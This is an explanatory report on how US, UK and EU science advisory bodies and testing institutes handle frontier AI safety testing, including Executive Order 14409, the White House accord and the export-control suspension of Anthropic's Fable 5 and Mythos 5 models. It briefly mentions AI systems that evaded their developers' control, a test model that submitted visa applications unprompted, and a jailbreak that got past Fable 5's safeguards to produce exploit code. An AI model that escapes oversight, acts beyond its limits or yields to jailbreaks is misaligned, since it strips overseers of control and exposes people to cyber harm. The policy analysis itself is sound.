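# Government science advisory bodies and AI safety testing standards

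## What are science advisory bodies, and what is an AI safety testing standard?

Science advisory bodies are the officials, offices and expert groups that governments consult about scientific evidence before making decisions. *Glossary of Terms* (Allen and Hernández-Mondragón, 2026) defines an expert body as a group with relevant expertise that a government appoints to advise its decision-makers. Formal science advice developed after the Second World War, at first mostly for defence (Gluckman, Quirion and colleagues, *Principles and Structures of Science Advice*, 2022). It later spread to the environment, social policy and technology, and recently to advanced AI.

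An AI safety testing standard is an agreed specification of what to test in an AI model, how to test it, and what counts as passing. Companies may follow one voluntarily, or a law may require them to. Governments especially want these standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A science adviser can warn a prime minister that a frontier model might help criminals attack hospitals, but someone else usually has to test whether a given model can do so, and a third party has the power to make its developer respond.

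### Five kinds of body

Many governments have a chief science adviser, a senior scientist with direct access to the head of government. The United States appointed its first presidential science adviser in 1957, and *Science Advice to Governments* (Wilsdon, Allen and Paulavets, 2014) lists similar posts in Australia, India, Malaysia and elsewhere. Britain's adviser, Angela McLean, reports to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* explains that no statute defines the job. John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, called it "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion."

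The adviser has access to political leaders. During the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, the adviser David King met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks. Gluckman and colleagues think that informal advice, in conversations and comments, often has more effect on policy than formal studies. This access can also look like too much influence for one person. That worry was central to the European Commission's decision to scrap the post of chief adviser after one presidential term and appoint a group of seven instead.

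The adviser usually has an office with permanent staff. In Washington this is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the sections that follow it, the director's "primary function" is to give advice, and the office supplies the President with scientific analysis of major federal policies. The director also advises on research budgets. Wilsdon and colleagues call the use of evidence in policymaking "science for policy" and the management of the research system "policy for science". They recommend keeping the two apart where possible, because an adviser who also argues for research money can look like a lobbyist for science. Britain's equivalent, the Government Office for Science, says in *About us* that it advises the prime minister and cabinet, coordinates the chief scientific advisers in the ministries, and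 convenes experts in emergencies.

A council brings in people from outside government. In the United States, this is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). President Trump's order setting up the present council allows up to 24 members (*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Federal Register, 2025). Two White House officials, the President's assistant for science and technology and the special adviser for AI and crypto, chair it. The outside members serve without pay, and the council lapses in January 2027 unless the President extends it. Britain has a similar body, the Council for Science and Technology. The prime minister appoints its members, and the chief scientific adviser is one of its two chairs, according to its *Terms of reference*. Governments can drop a council about as easily as they create one. Britain set up an AI Council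 in 2019, but it stopped meeting in 2023 when the technology ministry turned to ad hoc advice, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia*.

An expert panel backed by statute is harder to abolish, and the statute can give its members rights that a council lacks. The main example is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. *Article 68* requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to provide for a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for renewable 24-month terms. Under *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), they may send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

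Testing institutes employ researchers to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since September 2026. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set limits on its institute from the start. In the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. CAISSI is in a similar position. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by its parent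 agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes both the center's agreements with developers and the standards it helps industry write as voluntary.

| Kind of body | Example | Advises? | Measures models? | Can oblige a developer to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief science adviser | Britain's government chief scientific adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser's office | OSTP | Yes | No | No |
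| Council of outside experts | PCAST | Yes | No | No |
| Statutory expert panel | EU scientific panel | Yes | Advises on methods | No, but its alert may lead the Commission to act |
| Testing institute | AISI, CAISSI | Yes | Yes | No |

Only a legislature, or a regulator with statutory powers, can order a developer to run a test. A large customer can apply weaker pressure by making a test a condition of purchase.

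### Where the testing institutes came from

In November 2023, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed on a declaration about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), lists ten countries, the EU, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. China is not on the list. The participants accepted that developers are responsible for testing their own models, and the governments recognised that they have a growing role in making sure outsiders test them too, before and after release. Shared standards were to follow "in due course".

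Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the institute grew out of an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the same week, the US government announced its own institute inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), tasked it with evaluating the most advanced models and helping to develop standards for testing them. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

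DSIT gave two reasons for the state to do any testing. Some tests involve national security and need knowledge that only governments hold. Also, in 2023 the companies that built the most advanced systems did most of the evaluations of them, and nobody outside those companies could verify the results.

### The parts of a testing standard

A usable standard has to specify the harm it tests for, the tasks it uses, how much effort testers put in, the threshold, and what happens when a model crosses it. A hypothetical test of cyber ability shows how these fit together.

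The first step is to choose which harm to test for. DSIT's 2023 priorities were broad, covering misuse by criminals and other attackers, damage to society, weak safeguards, and loss of human control over AI systems. CAISI's mandate for national security testing is to focus on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Suppose the government specifically fears that a criminal with little training will use a model to break into a hospital's computers and shut them down.

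Nobody can run that experiment on a real hospital, so the testers use substitute tasks. They build 40 practice networks, each with a known weakness and a hidden file, and the model solves a task if it retrieves the file. These tasks only roughly match a real attack. A practice network has no staff watching for intruders, which makes the test easier. But the test could also understate the danger, because a real criminal may need only one weak hospital out of hundreds.

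Testers could instead give the tasks to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and compare how far each group gets. The difference, called the model's "uplift", is closer to what the government fears, but measuring it takes more people and more time. Methods are still in draft, and NIST is taking public comments on a guide to evaluating uplift until February 22, 2027.

The score also depends on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to draw the ability out of the model. They can ask once and record the answer, or they can give the model hacking software, improve the instructions, turn off its refusals and let it try repeatedly. Suppose the model has a one-in-ten chance of solving any given task on a single try. With one try per task, it should solve about 4 of the 40. If it gets ten independent tries per task and needs only one to work, its chance of failing all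 ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. It then has about a 0.65 chance of solving each task, and the expected score rises to about 26. In practice, repeated tries at the same task often fail for the same reason, so the gain would be smaller. A one-try test can still understate what the same model could do for an attacker who keeps trying.

The threshold is the score at which people treat the model differently. If it is 20 out of 40, the model passes comfortably with one try per task but fails with ten. Setting the threshold is only partly a scientific question, because a low one delays useful products and a high one exposes hospitals to more risk. Wilsdon and colleagues warn that appeals to facts cannot resolve a conflict of values. Gluckman and colleagues conclude that advisers should supply evidence and options and leave value judgements to policymakers.

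That division of labour is sensible but hard to maintain in a test like this one. Allowing ten tries instead of one changed the score by 22 points, probably more than any minister would change the threshold, yet the choice looks technical and testers would normally make it themselves. A government that sets the passing score but not the number of tries has not really decided how strict its test is.

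Some thresholds can be applied without testing the model. For example, lawmakers can set a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^26. A compute threshold is easy to state in a law, but it measures the size of the training effort, not whether the model can do something dangerous such as hack into a hospital's computers.

Finally, a standard specifies what follows from the score. A developer whose model scores 20 or more might have to tell the government, strengthen the model's safeguards, sell it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. A test with no such consequence is a measurement but not yet a standard. A low score may understate a model's abilities, since DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do. A model that solves 12 tasks has shown that it can solve at least those 12, and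 it might solve more with better elicitation. Scores also vary by chance from run to run.

### Four degrees of force

The same cyber test can bind a developer tightly or not at all, depending on what kind of document contains it.

- Guidance is advice on how to test well. NIST's draft on automated tests of language models is an example. When it asked for comments in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Guidance might recommend that testers report how many tries they allowed. A developer can ignore it without breaking any promise.
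- A voluntary framework is a public promise. Leading American AI companies made commitments of this kind to the White House in July 2023. A developer might pledge to hold back any model that scores 20 on the cyber test. If it breaks the pledge, it risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers.
- Formal technical standards come from standards organisations, whose members negotiate a text precise enough for two laboratories to run the same test. For the cyber test, that text would fix the design of the 40 networks and the number of tries. Private companies lead this work in the United States, and a 2026 report from NIST lists testing methods among the subjects where AI standards are urgently needed. Following a formal standard remains voluntary until a law, a regulator or a buyer insists on it.
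- Legal requirements carry penalties or other enforcement. Allen and Hernández-Mondragón define legislative instruments as laws that "mandate, prohibit or authorise actions". A law could oblige every developer above a certain size to run the cyber test and report the score.

Whether a testing standard is legally binding is separate from how precise it is. A legislature can require "adequate testing" but let the developer choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold, so a company could comply by prompting its model once. A formal standard can specify every detail and still be voluntary.

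### Crash tests for cars and tests for AI

Garance Burke of the Associated Press compared AI testing with car testing in a report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a US government agency, runs cars carrying crash-test dummies into walls. It then analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards for vehicle safety.

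AI developers do most of the testing themselves. Outside checks have grown since 2023. The AI Security Institute reports in *About* that it has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading systems before and after their release. But unlike the car agency, neither it nor CAISSI can turn its findings into a binding national standard. Publication is also less dependable. Burke reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, though NIST still lists draft guidance from the centre.

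AI safety tests differ from car crash tests partly because of what is being tested. Driving a car into a wall is a fairly close stand-in for a real collision, and the result doesn't depend much on who runs the test. A model's score depends heavily on the tester's skill and patience, so a public agency for AI would have to settle on a testing method before its results meant much.

Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems that had evaded their developers' control, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

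## What do the US President's science adviser and advisory council do on AI risk?

The US President's science adviser and advisory council write and recommend AI policy. They don't test models and can't order developers to test them. They have influence mostly because the adviser's office drafts many of the documents that set out what the White House wants from AI companies. Those documents have changed a great deal since 2022. Under President Biden, the office called for testing risky automated systems before use. Under President Trump, it has backed voluntary security evaluations and research on testing methods, and the adviser helped prepare a proposal that Congress not create a new AI regulator.

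### The adviser and his office

Michael Kratsios directs OSTP. The Senate confirmed him on March 25, 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The White House still called him director in October 2026. In Trump's first term, he was US chief technology officer and later the acting head of research at the Defense Department.

Kratsios is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The Senate has to approve the OSTP director but not the assistant, according to AIP's *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D*. One person need not hold both posts; Kelvin Droegemeier ran OSTP in Trump's first term without the assistant's title. The order that re-established PCAST makes the assistant a co-chair, so a director without that title would have no guaranteed place on the council.

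In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress made OSTP responsible for coordinating federal support for AI research and development. The same law required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Executive Order 14409 also gives the science adviser a consultative role on frontier models, but other agencies test them.

### The advisory council

PCAST has a weaker legal basis than OSTP. President Trump created the current council through Executive Order 14177, three days after taking office, and abolished Biden's council in the same order. Under the order, the council responds to requests for analysis from the President or its co-chairs. Federal agencies must give it scientific and technical information when the co-chairs ask, as far as the law allows. The council can form technical subgroups, and its co-chairs can request security clearances for members so that it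 can advise on classified matters. The Energy Department funds the council.

These powers could be useful on AI risk, since government agencies hold some of the evidence about what frontier models can do. But the powers apply only to agencies, so a developer can refuse if PCAST asks for its test results.

The council may run past its original end date of January 2027, because the Federal Register (2025) lists another order, signed on September 29, 2025, that continues it.

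The new PCAST had no announced members for its first 14 months. Representative Valerie Foushee complained in a letter that there were no recent public records of its progress or membership. The White House named the first 13 members on March 25, 2026. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reported that almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies, and only one, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists. The industry members of earlier councils were usually research heads or chief technology officers. The White House said it would appoint more members soon.

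A technology executive may know a great deal about AI without knowing how to design an experiment or judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The council would probably have to rely more than its predecessors did on staff and subgroups for questions about testing.

Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, co-chaired PCAST with two outside scientists, Frances Arnold and Maria Zuber, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). Under Trump, the co-chairs are Kratsios and David Sacks, both White House officials. The White House named Sacks as its special adviser for AI and crypto, but AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* says he had "most recently served" in that post, which suggests he had already left it.

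When the White House announced the members, Sacks wrote that they would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. Kratsios mentioned "opportunities and challenges" for American workers. Neither mentioned testing or safety in the passages Taylor quotes.

### What Biden's advisers asked for

OSTP published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The first of its five principles was that automated systems should be safe and effective. OSTP wanted developers to test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards, and independent evaluators to check the systems and publish the results where possible. It said a bad result could be a reason not to deploy a system at all.

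The Blueprint mainly covered systems that make or shape decisions about people, for instance in hiring, lending or medical care. It was non-binding and did not set tasks, a level of effort for testers or a threshold.

The Blueprint had some influence on later policy. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which named the Blueprint among the steps it built on. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

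PCAST's main AI report under Biden, *Supercharging Research*, was about using AI to speed up science, not about AI risk. The council considered it for approval on April 23, 2024. Its main recommendation on measurement was that agencies keep funding research on benchmarks for properties such as accuracy and fairness. That research might improve tests over time, but the report did not recommend that any developer have its systems tested.

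### Evaluations in the 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. OSTP led the drafting, drew on more than 10,000 public comments, and now oversees the plan's implementation. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in the AGORA archive of AI policies, contains two main passages on evaluation.

The first is about building up the skills and tools for testing. It recommends that:

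- NIST and its testing centre, then called CAISI, publish guidelines so that federal agencies can evaluate AI systems for their own purposes
- NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies support research on how to measure AI models
- CAISI bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods
- the government pay for secure sites where researchers can try out AI systems in realistic settings
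- the Commerce Department convene a NIST consortium to develop better measurement techniques

The administration also wrote that regulators should "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law. This could eventually make some tests compulsory. For example, an agency that already regulates medical devices might require a particular evaluation before it approves an AI product. The plan does not set a date or specify a test.

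The second passage, on national security, recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models "in partnership" with developers, for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that America leads in AI, so the dangers in American models show what its adversaries will soon have. The government can use these tests to learn which threats to prepare for, even if they have no effect on a model's release. The plan also recommends that CAISI look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, and evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

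The plan is much firmer about synthetic DNA. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." The administration was therefore willing to impose a binding safety requirement where it could make one a condition of federal funding. The plan has no comparable requirement for frontier models, even though it recommends that CAISI test them for dangers that include help with biological weapons.

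Most of OSTP's own assignments in the plan do not involve testing models. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and to help DNA suppliers share data about suspicious customers. It was also to lead a new plan for federal AI research that prioritizes work on understanding and controlling models.

Outside lawyers saw promise in the AI Action Plan's passages on evaluation. Bullock (2025) welcomed the security evaluations in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written the day the plan was published, but thought the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI's findings could prompt other agencies to regulate if the findings revealed a risk that existing rules could cover.

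Six months later, Kratsios reported on progress to a House subcommittee. In his written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), he described the inquiry into burdensome regulations, a large programme for using AI in science, faster construction of data centres, and exports of American AI. He also said the administration was resisting global AI governance at the United Nations and elsewhere. He did not mention model evaluations. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its work may have continued without appearing in his statement, but testing was evidently not his main priority in reporting to Congress.

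### The March 2026 framework

In December 2025, President Trump told Kratsios and the special adviser for AI and crypto to draft recommendations for a national AI law, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The White House released the resulting *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on March 20. It is a few pages of short proposals to Congress, none of which would require a developer to test a frontier model.

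The framework's closest proposal to testing is that Congress should ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and make plans to deal with any dangers, partly by consulting developers. The framework does not mention CAISI, which the Action Plan had put in charge of such evaluations eight months earlier.

Other proposals would make mandatory testing less likely. The White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and to rely instead on existing regulators and "industry-led standards". It also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. A state law requiring developers to test their models would probably count as regulating development, so Congress would be blocking state testing requirements without creating a federal one.

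The administration justified this by arguing that 50 different state laws would hurt American competitiveness, and that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy. A single federal testing rule would also address those concerns, but the framework doesn't propose one.

The White House did favour some binding rules to protect children. In its framework, it recommended that Congress require AI services that minors are likely to use to include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. To enforce such a law, someone would have to check whether the features worked, but the framework doesn't specify who.

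Only Congress can turn these proposals into law. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), based on a July 1 copy of the document, still listed the framework as a proposal.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the President suggested that the Justice Department would watch the AI industry closely. Later that month, on September 29, he hosted AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories.

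The companies promised stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations, and board oversight of frontier AI development, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). An independent evaluation could be a check on a developer, depending on who carries it out and what they test. The accord encourages the companies to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices", so they would help decide later what the evaluations test.

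Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

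### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force to take the accord further. Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering
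- Scott Kupor, who joined the administration as head of its personnel office

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the force. Neither Kratsios nor anyone from CAISSI is one of its four leaders.

The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its leaders have powers in their other jobs. The FTC, for example, can take action against a company that deceives consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. That might give the accord some legal weight, at least where customers relied on a promise. But the 2025 Action Plan directed the FTC to make sure its older investigations did not "unduly burden AI innovation", so Ferguson may be reluctant to use the power this way.

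The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI. Counted from October 15, the window closes on February 12, 2027.

The leaders then divided up the work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. Michael would build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.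 The White House account of the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

The government can learn from incident reports what a model has already done, but testing might reveal the same ability before anyone is harmed. Testers can also use the reports to improve their tests, by turning real incidents into test tasks.

The Force has not yet decided who will write the safety standards that the accord calls for. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its own members. Clayton oversaw such a body in finance when he headed the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety and judge their own results. He wants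 a national laboratory or a federally funded research centre to help choose what to measure, and he would give outside groups a formal say. The finance body has thousands of members and public-interest directors on its board. A few companies could much more easily control an AI body that started with six members.

### The report from PCAST

At the October 15 meeting, the Force also agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk. Because the Force has no scientific adviser among its leaders, the report is the clearest route for formal science advice into its work. The council's first members included the heads of Meta and Nvidia, both of which signed the accord.

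The report is to evaluate risk in three areas. "Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection" covers attacks on systems such as hospitals and power grids. "Biosecurity and dual-use applications" covers tools that can do both good and harm, such as a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine but might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. "Model control and accountability" covers whether developers can keep a model within the limits they set, and who is responsible when it exceeds them. The visa applications would be a natural case to study in this third area.

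The Action Plan's list for security testing already included cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Chemical and nuclear weapons don't appear in the report's three headings, so PCAST would have to cover them under "dual-use applications". Control is a newer subject for official risk assessment, since the plan mostly treated it as a research problem.

The areas are also close to those Nguyen expects the companies to measure if left to themselves: whether AI can develop itself, what it can do in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. He thinks civil society groups would add harms such as leaks of personal information and dangers to children. PCAST could cover some of these under accountability, but the Force has not given them their own heading.

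PCAST's task is to evaluate risk, not to write a testing standard. Its report would be more useful for testing if it compared existing evaluations and explained which predict real harm. PCAST could in principle do this, since it can request technical information from agencies and seek security clearances for its members, but a few months is a short time for such work.

There was no public sign of the report by early December 2026. On December 4, OSTP's news page did not list it, and the newest item was an October 29 agreement with Finland. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion article published on December 3, described the Force as still working within its 120 days. PCAST would have to deliver its report well before February 12 for the findings to shape the Force's recommendations.

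## Who tests frontier models for the US government, and against what standard?

The US government divides the testing of frontier models between the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. CAISI runs unclassified evaluations that also cover biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't pass or fail models. Developers take part in both schemes voluntarily. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models that were already in use.

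### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of the order is about defending computer systems against hackers who use AI, but Section 3 covers testing. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release.

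| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmark and the framework | The Treasury; the Defense Department, through the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the President's science adviser; the Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others at the Defense Department |
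| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government together | Not specified |

The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, can comment at the first two stages but doesn't decide anything at either. NIST has a smaller role. The three departments have to consult it on the design, but it is not listed among those the NSA consults about which models are covered. This is odd because NIST is the government's measurement specialist and already had testing agreements with five developers.

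A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA decides, using the classified benchmark and threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and confidentiality.
4. The developer and the government pick trusted partners, who get the model before other customers.
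5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. They are a maximum, so a two-day review would satisfy the order. The trusted partners are included mainly to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, the President mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that should get better cyber tools. A hospital that has a powerful model a few weeks before criminals do can use it to find and fix its weak points.

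Under its final clause, section 3 can't be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the government can't use it to block a release, however high the model scores.

The order contains only some parts of a testing standard. It names the harm, hacking, and puts someone in charge of the threshold. The tasks and the threshold itself are classified. When a model crosses the threshold, the government gets an early look and some defenders get a head start. Section 3 does not require the developer to strengthen its safeguards or fix problems the government finds.

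The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

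### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the President signed the order, and well before the benchmark was due, the government intervened against a model directly.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

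At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the government to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over the government's secrecy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

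The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a good argument that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, although it comes from the company whose product was at stake.

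Officials might reasonably worry less about what the jailbreak had produced so far than about what else it could unlock in a much stronger model. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had only reached a "safety margin". Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for hacking requests, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. To check that claim, an outsider would need access to the model and its safeguards, and time to try variations on the jailbreak.

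The government lifted its restrictions in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune.

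In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." If that accurately describes CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the government's own testers thought well of the protections that the Commerce Department had found inadequate.

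Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The government would get the safeguards too, so it could try to break them before release. That goes further than section 3 of the order, which mentions only access to models.

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started drafting one. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

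- How much does it add to what existing tools can already do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same. The scale would still need a threshold for government action and someone other than the developers to score findings.

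The clause against licensing in section 3 did not prevent any of this because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework therefore knows that the Commerce Department may be able to restrict its model whether or not it joins. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the Anthropic suspension affects companies' compliance.

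Anthropic disagreed with the suspension but said the government should have the power to stop a release, under a law with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts."

### The unpublished framework

The administration met its August 1 deadline. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official gave no details of the contents. The White House also wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official told Axios that although such things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

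Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The administration would answer that the framework is voluntary, as the order requires. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how much pressure the framework puts on companies to join.

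OSTP released the first records, totaling 132 pages, in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all of the substance was blacked out. The pages did show that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The office did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

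- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
- a seven-page draft, dated May 24, of an executive order on AI security
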